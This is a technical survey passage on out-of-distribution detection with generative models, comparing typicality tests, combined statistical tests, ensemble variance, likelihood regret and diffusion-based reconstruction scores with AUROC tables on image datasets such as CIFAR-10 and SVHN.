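A typicality test detects slightly worse than raw likelihood where raw likelihood already works, because the test's upper limit on likelihood only adds false alarms there. DoSE mostly avoids this loss. It also separates CelebA from CIFAR-10, although Nalisnick and colleagues had described the overlap in their likelihoods as a fundamental limitation. CIFAR-100 remains almost indistinguishable from CIFAR-10.

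The CelebA result needs caution because the summed version scored 0.945 on mirror images of the model's own test faces, which are still ordinary faces. The statistics may therefore respond partly to small image details that have little to do with content.

Without OOD data, a user can't know which statistics will help. Morningstar and colleagues tested the effect of a poor choice by adding random statistics to the score for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Adding ten thousand useless ones lowered AUROC by only about 1%. Adding about 80 deliberately misleading ones, which gave every outlier the most typical possible value, lowered it by the same amount.

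### Combining significance tests

Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine typicality with a classical method, Rao's score test. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the new inputs. The score statistic is

$$S = \nabla\ell(\theta)^\top I(\theta)^{-1} \nabla\ell(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(\theta)$ shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit the new inputs better. It should be small for inputs that resemble the training data. The Fisher information matrix $I(\theta)$ adjusts for how much the gradient usually varies in each direction. For a network with millions of parameters, this matrix is too large to store or invert, so Bergamin and colleagues replace it with a diagonal matrix or leave it out.

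A $d$-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance and an adjustable mean shows why the two tests complement each other. At a fitted mean of zero, the score statistic is the squared length of the sum of the inputs. A batch of $n$ copies of one typical sample passes the typicality test because each copy has an ordinary likelihood, but its score statistic is about $n^2 d$, compared with $nd$ for independent samples. Conversely, an input at the origin has a score statistic of zero but a highly atypical likelihood.

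To put the two statistics on the same scale, Bergamin and colleagues turn each into a p-value, the share of held-out ID inputs with a higher value. Fisher's method then combines $k$ p-values:

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

An input with p-values of 0.5 and 0.001 has an $X^2$ of 15.2. For two independent tests, $X^2$ exceeds 9.5 for only 5% of ID inputs, so this input fails at the 5% level even though one of its p-values is unremarkable. An input with two p-values of 0.2 passes, because its $X^2$ is 6.4. P-values also let a user control the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs.

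The combined test was more accurate overall than its parts and could compete with detectors designed for particular kinds of model. It works with any generative model whose gradients a user can compute, but it is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every input.

### Checking that the leftovers look like noise

A flow provides another way to test typicality, since it maps each image to a vector $z$ that should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian. The simplest test measures how far the length of $z$ is from $\sqrt{d}$. Nalisnick and colleagues tried a version of this test, and it performed poorly. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25, while the likelihood-based test flagged every batch of 10. With FashionMNIST as ID data, the length-based test flagged no MNIST batches.

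*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) explains that very unusual vectors can have an ordinary length, because length is only a single number. For example, in 3,072 dimensions, a vector with one entry of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else passes the test, although no real Gaussian sample looks like that.

Wang and colleagues look for patterns within the sequence instead. They use an autoregressive model to predict each pixel value from the ones before it, and keep the prediction errors, or residuals. If the model predicts ID images well, no linear pattern should remain in their residuals, whereas unfamiliar images should leave some structure unexplained. The Box–Pierce statistic measures the remaining structure:

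$$Q = d \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat{\rho}_l^{\,2}$$

Here $\hat{\rho}_l$ is the correlation between residuals $l$ places apart. For independent residuals, each term adds about 1 to $Q$ by chance. A correlation of 0.1 at one distance adds about 31 when $d$ is 3,072. For images, Wang and colleagues count only correlations between pixels in the same column, because correlations at other distances mostly add noise.

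The white-noise test can catch sequences that pass a typicality test. Suppose a sequence repeats two values whose squares sum to 2. Its average squared value is exactly 1, so its Euclidean norm is typical. But each value from the third onward equals the one two places earlier, and the white-noise test detects this repetition.

The test also works with a much simpler model. Wang and colleagues fitted one multivariate Gaussian to the raw pixel values and used its linear predictions. The table compares single-input AUROC for both kinds of model. Two-sided likelihood flags inputs whose likelihood is far from the in-distribution median in either direction.

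| ID data | OOD data | Deep model, likelihood | Deep model, two-sided | Deep model, white noise | Gaussian, likelihood | Gaussian, two-sided | Gaussian, white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
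| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The plain Gaussian fails on house numbers in the same way as the deep models, so the failure doesn't require a neural network. With the white-noise test, the same Gaussian beats the deep model on five of the six pairs. A linear model of pixels doesn't represent objects, so these benchmarks reward sensitivity to low-level statistics, and a high score is weak evidence that a detector can detect unfamiliar content.

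To reduce such differences, Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 after removing the classes that resembled CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The white-noise test scored only 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It scored 0.84 when they applied the linear model to what a VAE had failed to reconstruct. That is unusually high for a near-OOD task without labels, though removing the most similar classes made the task easier. On synthetic images that blended pairs of ImageNet classes, the test had no consistent advantage over raw likelihood.

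Bomatter and colleagues return to the latent vector $z$, this time with a continuous normalizing flow. This model turns noise into an image by following a learned direction of movement step by step, and it can run the process backwards to turn an image into noise. For an ID image, the 3,072 entries of $z$ should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so one image supplies a large sample for a statistical test. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), combines two measurements:

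- The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted entries of $z$ with the values expected from a standard Gaussian. It detects a wrong mean, variance or shape.
- The power spectrum of $z$ shows how strongly each spatial frequency is present. For independent Gaussian entries, the standard deviation of the spectrum should equal its mean. A ratio well above 1 indicates repeating patterns.

SITN converts each measurement to its percentile among held-out ID images and uses the higher of the two percentiles. The vector with one large entry would now fail the test, because its other 3,071 entries are zero. Calibrating on ID data controls the false-alarm rate even if the flow is imperfect, although the test will miss more outliers if the flow is poor.

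SITN beat reruns of typicality and DoSE on five of six image pairs. It also had the highest average AUROC for detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images, scoring 0.85 across 19 kinds of corruption, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for raw likelihood. On JPEG compression, SITN scored 0.97 and DoSE 0.65, but DoSE did better on reduced contrast, with 0.70 against 0.60.

SITN's Anderson–Darling statistic flags some ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves visible traces of large uniform areas in $z$, even for CIFAR-10 images. The test therefore measures the flow's errors as well as how unfamiliar the image is. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture causes the traces.

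### Typicality or model error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject typicality as an explanation for the failure of raw likelihood. They consider two possibilities. House numbers might have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images but occupy too little volume to appear in samples. Or their true density might be zero, in which case the model's high density estimate is an error.

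Zhang and colleagues find the second possibility more plausible, because even an infinite supply of CIFAR-10 photographs would presumably never include a house number. Raw likelihood from a perfect model would perfectly separate two datasets that don't overlap. When datasets do overlap, no detector can be perfect, and a worse model can even be a better detector. They showed this by treating a Glow model as the true source of the ID data and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples less well than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

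They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. For example, if 100 independent binary values each have a 75% chance of being 1, the most probable sequence is all ones, but typical sequences have about 75 ones. Replacing one typical sequence of 75 ones with the all-ones sequence keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability, because the all-ones sequence is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the one it replaces. The typical set's high probability and small size therefore can't justify calling the all-ones sequence an outlier.

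A tiny model error can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are a million equally probable ID images and 10,000 possible outliers, whose true probability is zero. If a model assigns 1% of the total probability evenly to the outliers and the rest evenly to the ID images, each outlier has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each ID image has $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so every outlier ranks above every ID image. The average negative log-likelihood of the ID images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With 100 outliers, assigning them 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the model would generate an outlier only about once in 10,000 samples.

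On this view, the typicality test works because it compensates for a known kind of model error. If the model wrongly assigns outliers very high likelihoods, an upper limit on likelihood catches them. The results with model samples fit this account. When Nalisnick and colleagues estimated the entropy from Glow's own samples, which is the more direct way to locate the model's typical set, the test caught no NotMNIST batches of 25, but it caught all of them when they used training images instead. The successful version measures distance from the likelihoods of real ID data, which may not match those of the model's typical set.

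Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. A correct model can also give outliers higher density than inliers, as the Gaussian example shows. Wang and colleagues built a more realistic case by treating a VAE as the true source of the data. They made outliers by setting half of its hidden vector to zero, and these tended to have higher density under the VAE than its ordinary samples. But they designed these outliers to lie near a peak of the density, and a VAE gives every image some density, so the case doesn't show that SVHN's house numbers have a high density among real photographs.

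For the standard image pairs, model error better explains the high likelihood. Typicality still helps explain why the error doesn't show in the model's samples and why ordinary training does little to correct it.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the error directly by training PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the likelihood of OOD images. The model learned to give those images low likelihoods while keeping the likelihoods of ID images high, so the architecture can represent a better solution than ordinary training finds. But like outlier exposure, this correction requires examples of what the model should reject. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no test of a single input can do better than guessing against every possible source of outliers.

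## Comparing several fits of the same model

If the high likelihoods of house numbers come from model error, fitting the model more than once might reveal the error. A likelihood should change little between fits if the training data firmly determine it, so a large change may mean that it is accidental. Two corrections use this idea. One compares separately trained models, and the other adjusts a single model to each test input and measures how much the adjustment helps.

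### Penalizing disagreement

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five copies of a generative model on the same data from different random starting points. Their score is the mean of the five log-likelihoods minus their variance:

$$S_{\text{WAIC}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

WAIC stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a formula that estimates how well a model fits new data by correcting its fit to the training data. The original formula averages over parameters drawn from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of parameter values given the data. Exact sampling from the posterior is impractical for a large network, so Choi and colleagues use the separately trained copies of the model instead.

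Training raises the likelihood that each copy assigns to the training images, so the copies should assign similar likelihoods to images like them. The training loss does not directly set the likelihood of any particular unfamiliar image, so that likelihood may depend on a copy's initial weights. The variance term lowers the score of inputs whose likelihoods vary between copies.

Fairly little disagreement between models can cancel the higher likelihood of out-of-distribution images. In Nalisnick and colleagues' first experiments, SVHN images had an average log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than CIFAR-10 images. If five such models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN, or only 0.02 bits per dimension, would cancel the difference, because 48 squared is about 2,300. But the variance is in squared units, so its size relative to the mean log-likelihood depends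 on the unit of measurement. In bits per dimension, the same disagreement gives a variance of 0.0005, which is negligible next to a difference of 1.075.

Choi and colleagues did not expect the score to work on SVHN. They fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian and found that the score, like the likelihood, was highest at the origin, where samples almost never fall, so it can't test for typicality. Yet with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 1.000. A test of how far the latent vector $z$ lay from the typical shell reached only 0.744. Choi and colleagues suggest that SVHN likelihoods are very sensitive to a model's starting point and settings, and they did find that the length of $z$ varied more between copies of the model for SVHN than for CIFAR-10.

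The score also detected images that Choi and colleagues had altered to get a high likelihood. AUROC on these images rose from 0.001 to 1.000 for VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, presumably because an image altered to get a high likelihood from one model does not get one from the others. The ensemble hardly helped with credit card fraud, however. Its AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.946 for a single model and 0.991 for a classifier trained on examples of fraud.

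### Attempts to reproduce the result

Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result with their own five Glow models. The scores of SVHN images overlapped with or exceeded those of CIFAR-10 images. The group's training differed from Choi's in the optimizer and the use of early stopping, but neither difference affected the outcome.

Morningstar and colleagues, including Alemi, who co-invented the score, also tested it with five models. The table compares their AUROC results with the original ones. Both groups used Glow for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for FashionMNIST. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets.

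| ID data | OOD data | Choi, likelihood | Choi, ensemble | Morningstar, likelihood | Morningstar, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 | 0.931 | 0.950 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 | 0.995 | 0.893 |

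In the rerun, the ensemble still beat raw likelihood on most of these pairs, but it ranked most SVHN images as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 images. It also hurt detection where likelihood already worked. For Glow models trained on SVHN, the ensemble lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.802, which means the copies often disagreed more about ID images than about outliers.

Other kinds of model gave similar results. With five autoregressive models, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.221 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and 0.628 on their DNA task, where raw likelihood scored 0.626. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) reports gains over raw likelihood that varied by model type. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.332 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with continuous flows. A comparison table by Havtorn and colleagues lists 0.628 for this pair with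 PixelCNN, but that row matches Ren's DNA result on all three metrics and is probably a copying error.

*Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) found that the variance across five autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 was lower for unfamiliar SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images. Variance alone had an AUROC between 0.065 and 0.104, depending on how pixel values were modeled. With the datasets swapped, the AUROC was at least 0.939. Variance was therefore higher for CIFAR-10 images whichever dataset the autoencoders were trained on, so it seems to have reflected the complexity of the images more than their unfamiliarity.

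An ensemble's variance can't reveal an error that all its members make, and models with the same architecture and training data may share a preference for simple images. Nalisnick and colleagues' formula for constant-volume flows predicts such a shared error, since it gives higher likelihoods for SVHN at any setting of the weights. A shared error doesn't explain why Choi's own models gave such different likelihoods for SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that their flows give more stable likelihoods than Choi's Glow models did, but there were other failures with Glow, so a newer kind of model can't be the whole reason.

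### Refitting the encoder for one input

Likelihood regret needs only one trained model, a VAE. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, compute it in four steps:

1. Estimate the lower bound on the input's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Copy the encoder and train the copy to raise the bound for this input alone, leaving the decoder unchanged.
3. Estimate the bound again with the refitted encoder.
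4. Take the increase as the score, with a higher value marking the input as more suspicious.

They refit the encoder for 100 steps. A second version leaves the encoder's weights alone and directly adjusts the mean and variance that it produced for the input, for 300 steps. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the bound, $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ are the trained decoder and encoder, and $\hat{\tau}(x)$ is the best mean and variance for the input, the regret is

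$$R(x) = \mathcal{L}\big(x; \theta^*, \hat{\tau}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}(x; \theta^*, \phi^*)$$

The encoder has learned to produce good hidden vectors for images like those in the training data. For a familiar image, its first vector should be close to the best one, so refitting gains little. The first vector for an unfamiliar image may be poor, even if the decoder can reproduce the image well from a better one.

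Despite the name, the input's true likelihood under the model does not change, because that depends only on the decoder and the prior. As in Havtorn and colleagues' score, subtracting the two bounds cancels $\log p(x)$ and leaves

$$R(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\phi^*}(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{q}(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the correct distribution over $z$ for the input and $\hat{q}$ is the refitted one. Regret therefore measures how much of the encoder's error refitting can remove. In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate each bound from several samples of $z$, which makes it tighter. With unlimited samples, both estimates would approach $\log p(x)$ and the regret would vanish, so the score relies on the bound being somewhat loose.

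Suppose a VAE trained on photographs gives a new photograph a bound of −9,000 bits and a house number a bound of −7,000 bits. The house number ranks as more ordinary by raw likelihood. The true log-likelihoods are −8,930 and −6,780 bits, so the encoder's error lowers the bound by 70 bits for the photograph and 220 for the house number. Refitting the encoder reduces both errors to 20 bits and raises the bounds to −8,950 and −6,800. The regret is the size of this increase, which is 50 bits for the photograph and 200 for the house number. The house number therefore ranks as more suspicious by regret, although its likelihood is still far higher.

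Refitting the decoder as well would spoil the comparison, because a decoder with enough parameters can learn any single image, familiar or not. With the decoder fixed, refitting can change only the distribution over a hidden vector of 100 numbers, so the model can reproduce only what the decoder can produce from those numbers. When Xiao and colleagues refitted both parts, AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.195, about the same as for raw likelihood. Refitting the decoder alone gave 0.212, and refitting the encoder alone gave 0.875.

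Adjusting the mean and variance directly did slightly worse, at 0.843. Xiao and colleagues suggest that refitting the encoder's weights limits how far the hidden vector of a familiar image can move, which keeps the image's regret low.

### Earlier corrections on variational autoencoders

Xiao and colleagues developed regret because earlier corrections that worked on Glow and PixelCNN often failed on VAEs. The table gives AUROC for their VAEs. The rows for a model trained on SVHN come from the appendix to *Likelihood Regret*. The complexity score uses PNG, and the likelihood ratio uses Ren's damaged training images. The last column combines reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance between an input's hidden vector and the training average. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

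| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Regret | Complexity score | Likelihood ratio | Hidden-vector distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| FashionMNIST | Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.453 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
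| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.527 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.576 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.431 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.524 | 0.936 | 0.955 |
| SVHN | Single colour | 0.213 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.818 |

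Regret is the only score in the table that never falls below 0.69. Each of the other corrections fails almost completely on at least one pair, though the hidden-vector distance does so only when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. Changing the weight of the KL term in the VAE's training objective from 0.1 to 10 barely affected regret, which stayed between 0.835 and 0.873 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures of the complexity score to the narrow range of VAE likelihoods. The average log-likelihood difference between CIFAR-10 and random noise was 5.33 bits per dimension for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN, but only 1.86 for the VAE. The VAE results are probably in nats, because they give noise 5.98 per value, and independent random values from 0 to 255 need at least 8 bits each. In bits, the VAE difference would be about 2.7, half of Glow's. Random noise barely compresses,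 so its file size is large, and subtracting it outweighs this small difference and makes noise look ordinary.

The likelihood ratio depends on pixel-level detail, but a VAE must compress the whole image into a short vector and tends to smooth that detail out. The ratio also seems sensitive to its settings. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, Xiao and colleagues reached 0.924 after trying three perturbation rates and keeping the best, whereas Morningstar and colleagues used a fixed rate and got 0.503 with their VAE.

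Regret also does worse than other scores on some dataset pairs. The complexity score does better on SVHN and on single-colour images when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, regret scores below raw likelihood, the likelihood ratio and the hidden-vector distance. It is also weak on LSUN and CelebA, although the other scores are weaker still. Xiao and colleagues say these images have textures similar to those in CIFAR-10, which makes them hard to separate without class labels. Overfitting can also make regret less effective. Larger VAEs fitted CIFAR-10 test images less well, which raised the regret of ID inputs and slightly lowered AUROC.

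*Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) compared regret, the ensemble score, the complexity score and the likelihood ratio on VAEs across nine datasets. Nearly all did poorly when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. The paper's own correction stretches each image's contrast and then subtracts the log-likelihood that a perfect reconstruction would receive. It also did poorly with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, with an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.66 on every outlier dataset except random noise.

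Chauhan and colleagues blame the variety of images in CIFAR-10. A VAE has to reproduce each pixel in its place, which suits centred faces or traffic signs better than animals and vehicles in many positions. Training on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as frogs or ships, raised the average AUROC of their correction by 0.06 to 0.20. They also warn that a high score on CIFAR-10 against SVHN can come from overcorrection, since a method that succeeds there may fail when the two datasets swap roles.

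### Training cost and cost per input

The ensemble score multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of models. Bomatter and colleagues' flows took about 20 hours each to train, so five would need about 100 hours. Every test input then requires five likelihood calculations, though these can run in parallel and on large batches.

Regret requires training only one model but adds an optimization run for every test input. Xiao and colleagues report that it took under 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as their ordinary likelihood estimate. Chauhan and colleagues' correction needs a single pass through the VAE and ran 50 to 100 times faster.

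Havtorn and colleagues object that regret can't process inputs in batches. This is an obstacle when the encoder has to be refitted for each input. The version that adjusts only the mean and variance could in principle handle many inputs at once, because they would all share one fixed decoder, but it was slightly less accurate on most of the harder pairs.

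## Scoring inputs with diffusion models

Likelihood regret scores an input by how a model responds to it rather than by its likelihood. Diffusion models allow many more scores of this kind because they can restore an image from any amount of noise. Their likelihoods fail in the same way as those of older models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.091 for likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, in line with Kamkari and colleagues' result.

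One way to correct this likelihood is to divide the part of its bound that comes from low noise levels by the whole bound. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that this ratio performs comparably to the best generative detectors. Most diffusion-based detectors, however, use the denoising network directly instead of the likelihood.

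### What the denoiser computes

Let $x_\sigma = x + \sigma\epsilon$ be an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A denoiser $D$ that minimizes the average squared error on ID images learns the function

$$D(x_\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid x_\sigma] = x_\sigma + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of noisy ID images. The output is the average of all the clean ID images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is. The second equality, Tweedie's formula, shows that the denoiser moves the image in the direction in which the density rises fastest. With more noise, more clean images become plausible and their average becomes blurrier.

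Some detectors measure how closely the restored image matches the original. Others follow the image's path as it turns into noise, or estimate how much the plausible clean images differ from one another.

### Reconstruction from several noise levels

Before diffusion models, reconstruction-based detectors mostly used autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. The vector's length has to suit the data. If it is too short, the model rebuilds even ID images poorly, and if it is too long, the model rebuilds outliers well too.

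In a diffusion model, the amount of noise controls how much of the image survives, and a user can change it without retraining. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, therefore use many noise levels at once. Their method, DDPM-OOD, has four steps:

1. Add noise to the input at 100 levels, from slight to almost total.
2. Remove the noise step by step from each noisy copy, which gives 100 reconstructions.
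3. Compare each reconstruction with the input in two ways, by squared pixel error and by LPIPS, a perceptual distance between features of the image classifier AlexNet.
4. Express each of the 200 distances in standard deviations from its average on held-out ID images, and take the mean.

A model trained on SVHN produced reconstructions of house numbers that still resembled the originals after about 500 of the 1,000 noise steps. Its reconstructions of other images began to differ from the originals after 100 steps and barely resembled them by 400. Beyond about 700 steps, the noisy input holds so little information that the model essentially generates a new image.

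The table gives AUROC for each distance and for the two combined. The last column is the density of states score (DoSE), which Graham and colleagues ran on Glow.

| ID data | OOD data | Pixel error | Perceptual distance | Both | DoSE on Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 | 0.546 |
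| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.632 | 0.510 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.849 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, pixel error does worse than guessing, and DDPM-OOD's success comes entirely from the perceptual distance. That distance uses features AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, so DDPM-OOD relies on a classifier, much as SPEM does. The diffusion model still contributes, because the perceptual distance compares the input with the model's reconstruction of it.

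Upside-down images are a useful test because they have the same pixel values as the originals. Most other scores had AUROCs near 0.5 on upside-down CIFAR-10 images, so even the method's 0.632 is an improvement. The method did much better on medical scans, where a model trained on one type of scan was used to detect five others. Its lowest AUROC there was 0.993, compared with 0.549 for Glow's likelihood.

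A single noise level is less reliable than several. With one fixed level and pixel error as the score, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.378, and no level that Graham and colleagues tried worked for every pair of datasets. *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models* (2024) also found that the starting noise level strongly affects detection, and that a model can reconstruct unfamiliar scans accurately.

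### Inpainting and repeated projection

LMD, which Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, covers part of the image instead of adding noise, then has the diffusion model fill in the gap. A model trained on faces should fill a gap in a face correctly but put the wrong content into a house number. LMD repeats this several times and measures how much the results differ from the original.

Projection Regret, also from 2023, corrects for large backgrounds, which can dominate the distance between an image and its reconstruction. It adds noise to the image and removes that noise, which projects the image towards the ID data. It then projects the result again and compares the two changes. The background should change by a similar amount both times, so the comparison largely cancels its effect, as Ren's likelihood ratio does with a second model. Heng and colleagues note that the method uses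 a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can remove noise in very few steps.

### The path from image to noise

Heng and colleagues' DiffPath uses a deterministic version of the diffusion process and doesn't reconstruct images. Each image follows a fixed path to a point that looks like Gaussian noise. At each of ten steps along the path, the network predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in the image. The size of the prediction indicates how fast the image is moving, and its change between steps indicates how sharply the path curves.

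These quantities differ between datasets, but not always in the same direction. DiffPath therefore fits a density to their values on ID training images and flags inputs with unusual values, as DoSE does with a flow's statistics. The diffusion model does not need to be trained on any ID data. With a model trained on ImageNet, speed alone gave an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and curvature alone gave 0.965.

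A single measure of size ignores direction. Changing the sign of every pixel value, so that black becomes white, mirrors the path but leaves its speed and curvature unchanged. Curvature alone scored 0.500 on such negatives of CIFAR-10 images. The full method keeps the signs by using six numbers, which are the sums of the first, second and third powers of the predictions and of their changes, and it scored 0.994 on the same test.

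Across twelve dataset pairs, this six-number version averaged 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA, 0.850 with one trained on ImageNet, and 0.501 with an untrained network. Much of the CelebA model's advantage came from pairs that included CelebA, so training on one of the datasets still helps. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) reran DiffPath on scientific data and found that DiffPath scored marginally higher than the paper's own method.

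Heng and colleagues also found a flaw that can affect any comparison between datasets with different image sizes. Their ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images, so CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA images have to be shrunk. With this simple resizing, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999, because the detector was responding to the blur. When they first shrank the CelebA images to 32 by 32 and then enlarged both sets, so that both were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

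### When outliers are easier to restore

Reconstruction error assumes that a denoiser trained on ID data restores outliers less accurately. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show when this assumption fails. Let $p$ be the ID distribution and $q$ the OOD distribution, with ideal denoisers $D_p$ and $D_q$. The average error of $D_p$ on OOD images minus its average error on ID images is

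$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x - D_q(x_\sigma)\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - D_p(x_\sigma)\rVert^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\lVert D_p(x_\sigma) - D_q(x_\sigma)\rVert^2}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The first part compares how hard the two datasets are to denoise when each has its own ideal denoiser, and it is negative if the outliers are easier. The mismatch is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on outliers, and it can't be negative. If the outliers are easier by more than the mismatch, their average reconstruction error is lower than that of the ID data, so the score wrongly ranks them as more typical on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's split of the likelihood has the same form, with entropy in place of difficulty and divergence in place of mismatch.

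The earlier example of Gaussian values with mean 0 shows the reversal. The ID values have variance 1, the outliers have variance 0.25, and the added noise has variance 1. The ideal ID denoiser halves each noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.5 on ID values but only 0.3125 on outliers. The ideal denoiser for the outliers would have an error of 0.2, so the difference in difficulty is −0.3 and the mismatch is 0.1125. Their sum is $\Delta = -0.1875$.

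Javid and colleagues estimated both parts for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the outliers. They used a separate denoiser trained on SVHN for this measurement only. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage in difficulty, depending on the model and noise level. Their reconstruction error scored 0.148 as a detector with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.122 with CIFAR-100. Reconstruction error can therefore favour simple images almost as strongly as likelihood does.

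### Uncertainty about the clean image

EigenScore, by Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measures how much the plausible clean images vary. If a small change in the noisy image has a large effect on the restored one, the denoiser has little certainty about the original in that direction. An identity due to Miyasawa makes this exact:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D(x_\sigma)}{\partial x_\sigma}$$

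The largest eigenvalues of this covariance matrix give the variance in the most uncertain directions. The full matrix for a small colour image has over nine million entries, so EigenScore estimates these eigenvalues without computing it. It changes the noisy image slightly in a few directions, measures how the output changes, and repeatedly adjusts the directions towards those with the strongest response. The score is the sum of the top three eigenvalues over several noise levels, after standardizing each level on ID images.

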